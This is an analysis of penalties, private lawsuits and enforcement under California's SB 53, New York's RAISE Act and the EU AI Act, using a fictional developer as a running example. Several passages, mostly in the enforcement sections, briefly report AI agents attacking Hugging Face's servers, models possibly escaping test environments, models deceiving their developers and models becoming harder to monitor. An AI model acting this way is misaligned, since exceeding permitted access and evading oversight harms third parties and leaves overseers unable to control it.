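In 2016 California's Attorney General sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The state relied on the UCL and the False Advertising Law, which both cap penalties at $2,500 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Opposes Review of $302 Million J&J Pelvic Mesh Fine*. The trial court found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. It imposed $1,250 for each violation, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million. In the appeals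 court's opinion, McConnell (2022) described the penalties as punishment for "willfully circulating" misleading instructions and marketing.

The trial court reached these numbers partly by counting every piece of printed material that it estimated had been ordered to California and every brochure requested from the company, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *ATRA Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties*. The association, which represents business interests, objected to the method.

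The appeals court left most of the penalty in place but removed nearly $42 million for oral statements to doctors. Accounts of its reasoning differ. The National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* says that the repetitive activities of sales representatives were not separate communications. Justia's summary of *California v. Johnson & Johnson* attributes the reduction to a lack of proof of what the representatives actually said. The second account fits the court's finding about the evidence more closely. Under that account, the state could still count individual conversations in another case if it had better records of them.

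The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2023, but that does not mean it approved the counting method. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Johnson & Johnson v. California* (2023), which supported the company, argued that California law does not define a "violation" and so does not give fair notice of the penalty.

If a developer made a false statement about catastrophic risk on its website, California's Attorney General could try to count a separate violation of SB 53 for each person who read it. In *Jayhill* (1973), the Supreme Court of California counted violations by the number of people who received misleading sales pitches, not by the number of false claims in each pitch. If the same rule applied to SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation, a misleading page with 1,000 Californian readers could lead to a penalty of up to $1 billion.

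A court would probably not count SB 53 violations by the number of people deceived. Consumer protection law aims to protect each buyer from deception, so counting people makes sense there. SB 53's penalties depend on what the developer did, so it is more natural to count false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and departures from the framework. The cap of $1 million per violation is also too high for counting people. With as many violations as in the Johnson & Johnson case, it would allow a penalty of more than $275 billion, which no court would impose.

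The constitutional bans on excessive fines set an outer limit on penalties. In *R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a case about free cigarettes, the Supreme Court of California considered the defendant's culpability, the relationship between harm and penalty, penalties under similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay. A company with $20 billion in turnover would gain little by arguing that it can't pay, but if nobody suffered harm, it could argue that the penalty is out of proportion to the harm.

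### Breaches that last for months or affect several models

Suppose during 2027 Larkfield publishes no framework, releases three models without transparency reports, misses four quarterly summaries and fails to report one incident. If a court counts each missing document and the unreported incident once, the maximum penalty for the nine violations is $9 million in California and $25 million in New York.

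If the court instead counts each day without a framework as a new violation, there are 373 violations. The maximum penalty is then $373 million in California and about $1.1 billion in New York, compared with Larkfield's EU cap of $600 million. So New York's law could in theory be the most expensive of the three, but only if the court counts violations very aggressively.

Nine is the more plausible number. New York's legislature set a daily amount for the registration penalty in the same act, so it could have punished a continuing breach by the day here too, but chose not to. California also has laws that expressly penalise each day of a violation, but SB 53 does not. The Attorney General could reply that a single $1 million penalty gives a company no reason to stop once it has broken the law. That is a weakness of the statute, but a judge may leave it to the legislature to fix.

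Violations repeated across models are easier to count, because each new model needs its own transparency report. The count is less clear if Larkfield's framework promises an outside review of every model and the company skips it three times. The Attorney General would call this three failures to comply, while Larkfield might say it made one decision to stop using outside reviewers. A count of three seems more likely if the company decided separately on each release, since it had three chances to keep its promise.

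The New York maximum also depends on what "subsequent violation" means. The formula above applies the $3 million maximum from the second violation in a lawsuit onward. Larkfield could argue that this higher amount is meant for repeat offenders and applies only after a court has found a first violation. If a court agreed, Larkfield's maximum for nine violations in a first lawsuit would fall from $25 million to $9 million, and it would take 600 violations rather than 201 to reach the EU cap. The wording of section 1427 favours the attorney general because it refers to a first "violation", not a first judgment, but it does not settle the question.

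Time limits may also reduce the number of violations that can be penalised. California's general limit for suing over a statutory penalty is one year and New York's is three, both shorter than the Commission's five. SB 53's penalty provision sets no limit of its own, so California's Attorney General may be unable to penalise a missing report after a year unless the failure is continuing.

### How California's cap fell from $10 million to $1 million

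The penalty section of California's SB 53, as enacted, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for repeated or deliberate violations. Some secondary sources still give the maximum as $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft of the bill.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If the model caused serious harm or an imminent danger to public safety, its developer could have paid up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

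The first version of SB 53's penalty section left the amounts blank. In July 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to set them on a scale based on what the developer knew and how dangerous the violation was, according to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
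|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million for the first, $10 million for each later one |

The $10 million maximum would therefore have applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger more than once. A developer that unknowingly published a harmless report late would have had 30 days to correct a first violation without paying a penalty.

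In September the legislature replaced this scale with a single cap of $1 million. The committee's analysis from that month lists the reduction among the changes made to address opponents' concerns and calls the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. The maximum fell by 90% for the worst repeat violations but rose from $10,000 to $1 million for an accidental and harmless violation. The change also removed the 30 days allowed for correcting such a violation.

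This explains why industry groups still objected after the headline penalty fell. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and penalties only for material failures. Their objection to the missing grace period was reasonable, but $1 million is a maximum, and a court would be unlikely to impose it for a clerical mistake.

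Anthropic supported the September version. It argued that without the law, competition could push AI laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that companies should keep the promises in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. This argument supports having penalties, but it doesn't show that $1 million would be enough to counter competitive pressure. Similarly, industry's argument about paperwork justifies a low maximum for small mistakes but not for knowing and dangerous violations. The July scale had addressed both concerns.

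### How New York's caps fell from $10 million and $30 million

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers amended it afterwards. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reported that she pressed for much lower penalties. The March 2026 amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

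The legislature said it aimed to "limit critical harm" from powerful models. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" that were not specific enough. Her objection is a better reason to clarify the duties than to cut the penalties, although a large penalty is harder to defend when a company cannot tell what the law requires. Berman and Oberfield also describe strong pressure from technology companies and call the remaining penalties modest.

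New York probably also wanted to match California. The amendment lowered the cap for a first violation to exactly California's figure, and Morrison Foerster presents the change as part of a wider alignment between the two laws. New York kept the higher cap for later violations, so a company that repeatedly breaks the same rule in both states faces a higher maximum penalty in New York.

### What "severity" means in the state laws

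In both states, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but neither penalty provision defines "severity" or lists factors for a court to consider. A California judge might use the factors listed in the UCL, which include the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford.

The abandoned July scale, which sensibly measured severity by knowledge and danger, is another guide. The final law still varies the penalty with severity, so these tests can help even if a developer objects that the legislature removed them. It would be odd to treat a forgotten summary like a deliberate release without promised safeguards. The old amounts are a weaker guide than the old tests because the final law does not cap the penalty for a harmless mistake at $10,000.

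It is less clear whether the penalty should depend on the developer's wealth. "Severity of the violation" describes the conduct, so on a strict reading a company with $20 billion in turnover should pay the same as one with $600 million for the same breach. The Attorney General could argue that deterring the larger company requires a higher penalty. The dispute would matter more if the cap were higher, because $1 million is small for either company.

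A more severe violation can raise the penalty only as far as the cap. If Larkfield knowingly released a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the release violated its framework in one respect, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would still be $1 million. To get more, the Attorney General would have to prove further violations or sue under another law.

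## The absence of a private right of action and the routes that remain

A private right of action lets a person or company sue over a breach of a statute without waiting for a public authority to act. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets outsiders sue over a missing framework, an unreported incident or a broken safety promise. The AI Act has no private right of action either, although a separate EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue over breaches of the Act.

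Private individuals and companies can still act in other ways. They can complain to an authority, which may decide to do nothing. An employee fired for reporting a violation can sue her employer, but the court decides whether the employer retaliated and does not penalise the violation she reported. Someone injured by an AI system can claim damages under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, but must prove the injury and its cause, and usually also negligence or a defect in the product. A private right of action would let the claimant base the whole case on the violation.

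### How the two states exclude private suits

Under section 1427(2), in Public.Law's edition, nothing in the RAISE Act may be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action". This prevents New York courts from inferring such a right, as they sometimes do when a statute does not mention one.

California's SB 53 has no sentence ruling out a private right of action. It says only that the civil penalty is recoverable "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", in the text on AGORA. McGuireWoods (2025) wrote that the section allows enforcement actions by the Attorney General only, while Morrison Foerster (2025) applied the restriction to the civil penalty alone. Morrison Foerster's reading is closer to the text, and the difference matters to anyone seeking a refund or an injunction instead of a penalty.

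A private plaintiff almost certainly cannot sue under SB 53 over a missing framework. California courts infer a private right of action only if the legislature clearly intended one. SB 53 expressly lets employees sue over retaliation, but Steptoe concludes that it gives no private right for its other provisions. According to Metaverse Law, SB 243, a companion chatbot law passed in the same session, also lets injured individuals sue. These express rights suggest that the legislature deliberately left a broader one out of SB 53.

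SB 53's savings clause is almost identical to New York's, in Public.Law's text of section 1424, so the practical difference comes from the other laws available to private plaintiffs. In California, they can use the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans "unlawful" business practices. Only the attorney general can use New York's nearest equivalent, section 63(12) of the Executive Law. A New York customer can sue over deceptive practices under section 349 of the General Business Law, but the state's highest court held in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013) that breaking another statute is not enough by itself. The customer could therefore sue Larkfield, the fictional developer, for misleading the public about its safety tests, but not merely for failing to publish a framework.

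### Can a private plaintiff use SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law?

Under *Cel-Tech*, a UCL plaintiff can borrow a rule from another law, even one that does not provide for private suits. But the Supreme Court of California also held in that case that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to avoid a provision that actually bars the action. Whether private plaintiffs can borrow SB 53's rules therefore depends on whether the phrase "only by the Attorney General" is such a bar.

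The court has interpreted bars narrowly. In *Stop Youth Addiction* (1998), a private plaintiff sued the supermarket chain Lucky for selling cigarettes to children, a crime that only public officials can prosecute. Lucky argued that the legislature had created a complete and exclusive system for dealing with such sales. The court let the case continue because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL, not the criminal law.

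The California Supreme Court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of breaking a federal law on what banks must tell account holders. Congress had repealed the part of that law that let customers sue for damages, and the bank argued that this ruled out a UCL claim too. The court unanimously disagreed, largely because Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws on the same disclosures. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) read the decision as confirming that a plaintiff can base a UCL claim on a violation of any law, whether or not that law has a private right of action.

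The best precedent for a developer is *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), decided the same day. Justice Corrigan wrote that plaintiffs cannot base a UCL claim on California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act alone, because the legislature had meant only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce it. The policyholder, Yanting Zhang, could continue her suit because she also alleged false advertising and bad faith, which other law prohibits. Justice Werdegar agreed with the result but called the statement about the insurance act unnecessary and wrong.

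Larkfield would argue that SB 53 is like the insurance act, with the Attorney General in the commissioner's role. The law firm Seyfarth reads both 2013 decisions as prohibiting "unlawful" claims where the legislature specifically intended to bar private suits. Larkfield could add that the savings clause in *Rose* expressly protected state laws on the same subject, whereas SB 53's savings clause is general.

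The plaintiff would reply that the word "only" applies to a civil penalty, which private plaintiffs cannot obtain under the UCL. California's consumer privacy law expressly bars its use as the basis for a private right of action "under any other law", and SB 53 has no comparable wording. The plaintiff probably has the better argument, but *Zhang* makes the result uncertain. No reported case appears to have decided the question, and published commentary on SB 53 does not seem to discuss it.

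Even if a court accepted this argument, a private plaintiff could sue only if they had lost money or property because of the unfair competition, a requirement voters added in 2004 through Proposition 64. A plaintiff who wants to represent other people must bring a class action. The court can grant an injunction or restitution but not damages, and even if the plaintiff proves a violation, the judge can weigh fairness to both sides before ordering either remedy.

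Restitution covers only money that the defendant obtained from the plaintiff. A business that paid Larkfield $200,000 for access to a model because of a false safety claim could ask for some of it back. If Larkfield's agents broke into a company's servers, the company could cite its repair costs as lost money and seek an injunction, but it could not recover those costs as restitution because Larkfield never received the money. If Larkfield sent OES a quarterly summary three weeks late, probably nobody would have lost anything.

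A business customer may not need SB 53, because a misleading safety claim could count as a fraudulent practice under California's Unfair Competition Law even without a frontier AI law. SB 53 would add the most where a company secretly broke its framework without misleading its customers, but in those cases it is also hardest to show that a customer lost money because of the breach.

### Employees and members of the public

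SB 53 gives employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents an express right to sue over retaliation or a contract that forbids protected disclosures. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee who has authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, so an employee who goes to the press first would have to look for protection elsewhere.

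Suppose a safety tester at Larkfield tells the Attorney General that the company skipped a promised outside review, and Larkfield dismisses her a month later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Larkfield will find this difficult to prove if her performance reviews were good until she made the report.

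She can ask for a temporary injunction, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can also order Larkfield to pay her lawyers' fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Smaller developers face no civil penalty under the act, so retaliation is the only thing they can be sued for under SB 53. The protections also use a wider definition of a critical safety incident than the act's reporting rules do, under which theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. Staff who guard weights may therefore be protected even when the developer would not have to report the theft to OES.

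New York's employees depend on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It covers staff in any role and lets them seek reinstatement and lost pay, so a Larkfield accountant may be better protected in New York than under SB 53. But section 740 does not require the employer to justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence.

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to OES in California and, under the similar provision quoted by IRMI, to DIGIT in New York. They must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. Neither office has to review these reports, and neither law gives the people who file them a right to an answer or an appeal. Outsiders will often know too little to explain why an event qualifies, especially if it involves a model deceiving its own developer.

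Private parties can also publicize an alleged violation. The Midas Project could not bring a case under SB 53 itself, but it publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dispute might become the law's first test.

### Tort claims that use a developer's own framework

People have sued AI companies without relying on either frontier law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California, alleging negligence and a defective product. MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025) reports that in the same month Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who accuses OpenAI of abandoning its safety commitments, was opposing the company's motion to dismiss his lawsuit in Hawaii.

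SB 53 and the RAISE Act could make such claims easier to prove, because they require companies to write down what they know. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have long admitted internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that a company knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. It compares AI safety logs to the radio receivers in a 1932 case. An American court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working receivers, which could have picked up storm warnings, although few other owners had them. If Larkfield's risk assessment identified a danger and described a workable safeguard, the company would struggle to argue later that nobody could have expected the harm.

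Larkfield would not automatically be negligent if it broke its own framework. New York courts do not accept a breach of a company's internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care, because doing so would leave companies with strict rules worse off than companies with none. The injured person could reply that a frontier AI framework differs from an ordinary internal rule because the law requires the developer to follow it.

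California courts presume negligence if a company broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, so a single company suing over hacked servers might not qualify for this presumption. A court could also decide that the act was meant to inform the public rather than set a standard of care.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more concrete test for AI agents. A developer would have to build in specific safeguards, such as making an agent describe any high-risk action and get a person's approval before taking it. Courts could check for such features more easily than they could judge whether a company's whole safety programme was appropriate. However, a court could decide that constant approval requests would make an agent useless.

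Section 1427(3) of the RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Larkfield could blame a criminal who misused its model or a customer who switched off the safeguards, and it could use these ordinary defences in California too. The word "factor" is less clear, and Larkfield might argue that it covers the model's own unforeseeable behaviour. California's AB 316 bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The argument would probably fail in New York as well, because section 1427(3) only preserves defences that exist elsewhere in the law, and a company usually cannot avoid liability by blaming its own product as if it were a separate party.

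### Complaints and whistleblowers in the EU

If a company's complaint about the provider of the model it builds on leads the European Commission to open proceedings, the implementing regulation says the Commission must let the company express its views before closing them without a fine. The Commission has no such duty if it never opens proceedings. A complainant in an EU competition case is better off, because it can get a formal rejection and challenge it in court.

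Ordinary users cannot make this kind of complaint. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but those authorities have no power over the models themselves.

In November 2025 the AI Office also opened a channel through which whistleblowers with professional links to a model provider can report anonymously. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees in any role. If they show that they reported a breach and then suffered a disadvantage at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had another, justified reason. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example if the authorities did not act in time. A tester employed in San Francisco may gain little from these protections,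 because she would normally have to sue her employer in the United States.

### Claims in European courts

The AI Act does not say whether private parties can claim damages for breaches of the rules on models. The Court of Justice has allowed private enforcement of other EU regulations. In *Muñoz* (2002) it held that a grape producer could sue a competitor for breaking EU quality standards for fruit. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023) it held that buyers of cars with unlawful emissions software must be able to get compensation for any damage. In both cases the rules protected the kind of person who was suing. No court appears to have decided whether Article 55 protects individuals or only the public as a whole, and until one does, claimants cannot be sure that they can sue for a breach of it.

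The Representative Actions Directive comes closer to a private right of action. The AI Act amended the directive to cover breaches of the Act, so consumer organisations approved by a member state can sue over breaches that harm consumers' collective interests. They can seek an injunction and, where the law gives consumers a claim, compensation. A consumer organisation would struggle to show that consumers suffered because Larkfield sent the AI Office an incomplete report, but it would have a stronger case if Larkfield sold consumers a chatbot based on a model with poor safeguards.

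The revised Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving negligence. They must prove the defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A model provider can also be liable if its model was the defective component in another company's product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt the necessary national laws.

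Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for data used professionally or property used only for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover any losses from the July break-in.

The directive also helps claimants who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex product. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A claimant could plausibly argue that Article 55 is such a requirement, but the argument is untested. The court also considers interventions by product safety authorities when deciding whether a product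 is defective, so a Commission order restricting a model could strengthen later private claims.

Larkfield released its first model in October 2026, before the new directive applies. The 1985 directive would therefore govern that version, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software. A substantially changed version released in 2027 could count as a new product.

Suppose Larkfield releases such a version in January 2027 after skipping an outside review promised in its framework, and criminals use the model to disable a hospital's computers.

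| Who is affected | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester dismissed for reporting the skipped review | Retaliation suit under SB 53 | Suit under the general whistleblower law | Suit under national whistleblower law, if she works in the EU |
| A company that paid for the model because of the promised review | UCL claim for restitution or an injunction | Contract or fraud claim; section 349 if the promise was aimed at consumers | Claim under national law; complaint to the AI Office if it builds on the model |
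| The hospital | Negligence claim | Negligence claim | Claim under national tort law |
| An injured patient | Negligence or product liability claim | The same | Claim under the new directive, if the model was defective |

In all three places, the hospital and the patient would have to prove that the model made a real difference to the attack. If the criminals could have done the same with other tools, skipping the review may have had no effect.

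### Would a private right of action improve enforcement?

The main argument for private suits is that each state has left enforcement to a single elected official, the attorney general. An attorney general has many other laws to enforce and may prefer not to sue a large local employer, or may sue a company because it is unpopular. Private plaintiffs do not need that official's permission. But they may choose cases for the money they can recover, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's conduct is.

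California has tried private enforcement in insurance and abandoned part of it. In 1979 its Supreme Court allowed injured people to sue insurers directly for unfair practices under the insurance act. Nine years later it reversed itself, citing more lawsuits, unjustified settlement demands and rising insurance costs, as Corrigan recounts. This is good evidence that private suits can have large side effects, although plaintiffs in those cases could win damages. In *State Farm* (1996), an appeals court called similar fears about the UCL overblown because the UCL does not provide for damages. However, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *California's ever-expanding Unfair Competition Law* predicted a "slew of new cases" against insurers after *Zhang*.

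Critics also doubt private plaintiffs' motives. In *Stop Youth Addiction*, Lucky alleged that the plaintiff and its lawyers were suing for financial gain. The California Supreme Court called Lucky's concerns important but refused to judge the lawsuit by the lawyers' motives.

Such lawyers would find it easy to allege violations of SB 53. For instance, a transparency report must list the languages a model supports, so omitting one could be a violation. If anyone could sue over it, a company might pay a small settlement to avoid a larger legal bill, without making anyone safer. This has happened under Proposition 65, California's law on warnings about toxic chemicals, where lawyers' fees have made up most of the money in private settlements. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by limiting the right to sue to people who have suffered an injury, as SB 243 does. But that would also rule out suits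 over near misses, and a catastrophic risk may not injure anyone until the catastrophe happens.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts in tort cases should award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Developers would then have a reason to prevent disasters too large for any company to pay for. However, juries would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts on frontier AI disagree widely about such estimates.

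Private suits could also lead to conflicting rulings, with one judge finding a company's safeguards appropriate and another finding the same safeguards inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework as "legally unclear". Appeals courts can resolve conflicting rulings, but only if somebody sues, so the meaning of these frameworks may stay unclear for years if the attorneys general bring no cases.

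Discovery can be expensive for both sides, and in these cases it could also be dangerous, because plaintiffs might ask for model weights or test results about biological weapons. A judge can restrict who sees such material, but every additional lawsuit gives more people access to it. However, discovery may be the only way for an injured person to find out that a company skipped a test.

The objections are much stronger against letting anyone collect penalties than against letting anyone seek an injunction. Proposition 65 requires private plaintiffs to give public prosecutors 60 days' notice so that they can take over the case. A right to seek injunctions under SB 53, with a similar notice rule and no share of the penalties, would let outsiders act when the Attorney General does not, and would give them much less to gain from a settlement. Lawyers would still want their fees, so the right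 would work best if it covered only serious breaches, such as a missing framework or a skipped safety test.

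## What the enforcers have done so far and what holds them back

Enforcement intensity is how likely an authority is to pursue a breach, and how quickly and severely it does so in practice, as distinct from the maximum the law allows. By late November 2026, the European Commission had sent model providers two rounds of formal questions but had announced no proceeding, order or fine under the AI Act's rules for models. California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI, though not under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

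### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment popular in 1968.

Larkfield, the fictional developer with a turnover of $20 billion, stood to take in an extra $3.8 million by skipping a promised outside review and releasing its model a week early. The table uses that sum as Larkfield's gain and shows how likely a penalty would have to be to make skipping the review unprofitable.

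| Penalty | Chance needed to deter Larkfield |
|---|---|
| $1 million (cap for one violation in California) | Over 100%, so it cannot deter |
| $28 million (an EU fine at the same share of turnover as two early fines under another EU law, discussed below) | About 14% |
| $600 million (Larkfield's EU cap) | About 0.6% |

The chance of a penalty, p, is the product of several chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the skipped review, the authority pursues 30% of the cases it hears of, and it wins 70% of those. Then p is about 10%, and a $28 million fine is not enough. Raising the cap on fines doesn't improve any of these chances. Whistleblowers make discovery more likely, staff and political will make the authority more likely to pursue a case, and clear legal duties make it more likely to win.

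The formula leaves out delay and reputation. If Larkfield earns 10% a year on its money, a $28 million fine paid two years later costs it about $23 million in today's terms, and the chance needed rises to about 16%. Reputation can work against the regulator, since a company that reports its incidents may lose more customers than one that conceals them.

Losing the EU market may matter more than either. If a quarter of Larkfield's turnover comes from the EU, a two-month withdrawal of its models would cost it over $800 million in sales, which is more than the largest fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, as he says happened under earlier EU laws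 on data protection and cybersecurity.

Finally, the formula assumes that somebody decides to break the law. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face in July 2026. For accidents like that, G is the money and time a company saves by taking fewer precautions, and the company may not know how much it saves or how much risk it accepts in return.

### The Commission's questions to model providers

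Published accounts give different dates for the Commission's first requests for information (RFIs). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq to 29 August. In an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This rules out the 29th and is consistent with the 24th, a Monday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted on 1 September.

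The Commission sent two sets of questions. The first, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send requests to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

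The second set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* gives the same figure for all recipients worldwide. The figure mostly reflects a paperwork problem that the Commission could identify by looking at company websites, rather than a broad safety inquiry.

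According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and only then does the company risk a fine. Article 91 of the AI Act does not require this second request. If Euractiv is right, the Commission has chosen a more lenient procedure than the law requires, which would explain why it titled the letters "Simple request for information".

In October the Commission addressed the summer's incidents more openly. Its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the Commission's page on the panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also cites a Euronews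 report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient before sending its formal requests.

In her Dublin speech on 14 October, as quoted by Constantin, Virkkunen mentioned only requests for information. Some of the press called this an investigation. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that she had confirmed one, though she did not name the companies in the speech. The difference matters legally because the Commission must open proceedings and send preliminary findings before it can fine anyone.

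Virkkunen was blunter about companies that advertise how dangerous their models are. In remarks that the Swiss news agency AWP reported in October, she said that such statements might be marketing, but that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. She did not say that the Commission would stop such a release.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. Virkkunen announced this in an interview in Lisbon, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. According to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new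 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This is worrying for enforcement because, three months after gaining its powers, the Commission could not yet count the incidents at two companies it was watching closely. It is presumably less likely to find a breach at smaller or less cooperative providers.

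In early November, the Commission was still analysing the answers to its first requests. On 24 November, Uuk said the Commission was gathering information, and no proceeding, order or fine appears to have followed.

### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules are working because they have already made companies give information to regulators. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information is.

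Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to back full use of the Commission's powers, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results.

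The Commission has good reasons to be patient with its first case. If it lost in court, every provider would cite the judgment, and four months is a short time to collect evidence about models this complex. But developers replace their models every few months, so a slow case may end with an order about a model nobody uses any more. If a serious incident leads only to letters, providers may also conclude that a fine is unlikely.

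The most important incidents also pose an unresolved legal problem for the Commission because they happened during testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Regnier has said much the same. This position is narrower than the argument that duties apply throughout a model's life, and it is easier to defend politically because it does not restrict ordinary research. However, no article of the Act provides for duties to begin when a model escapes.

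A fine over the Hugging Face attack would therefore begin with a dispute about whether the Act applied at all. Fining a company for not publishing a training summary or for giving a misleading answer to an RFI would avoid that dispute, so the first fine under these rules may well be for one of these failures, even though the incidents made enforcement urgent.

### California and New York

| | First known formal step | Furthest step by late November 2026 | Penalty so far |
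|---|---|---|---|
| EU | RFIs, 24 August 2026 | Second RFIs to OpenAI and Anthropic, 6 November | None |
| California | Subpoena to OpenAI, September 2026 | Suit against OpenAI under general state law, 16 November | None |
| New York | Registration portal, 10 November 2026 | The same | None possible before 1 January 2027 |

California has gone furthest against a single company. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, while the Commission was still asking questions. When ECO asked what might come next, Virkkunen said that several American states were already investigating.

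None of this is enforcement of SB 53. The law had been in force for almost eleven months when Bonta sued. No suit, settlement or penalty under it appears to have become public. Bonta had good reason to use other laws in November, because a court can grant an injunction under them.

The lack of cases could mean that developers are complying, that Bonta has confidential inquiries open, or that nobody is checking. OES and the Attorney General must produce anonymised yearly reports from 2027. These could show that incidents happen often and lead to no lawsuits, but they will probably not identify the companies responsible.

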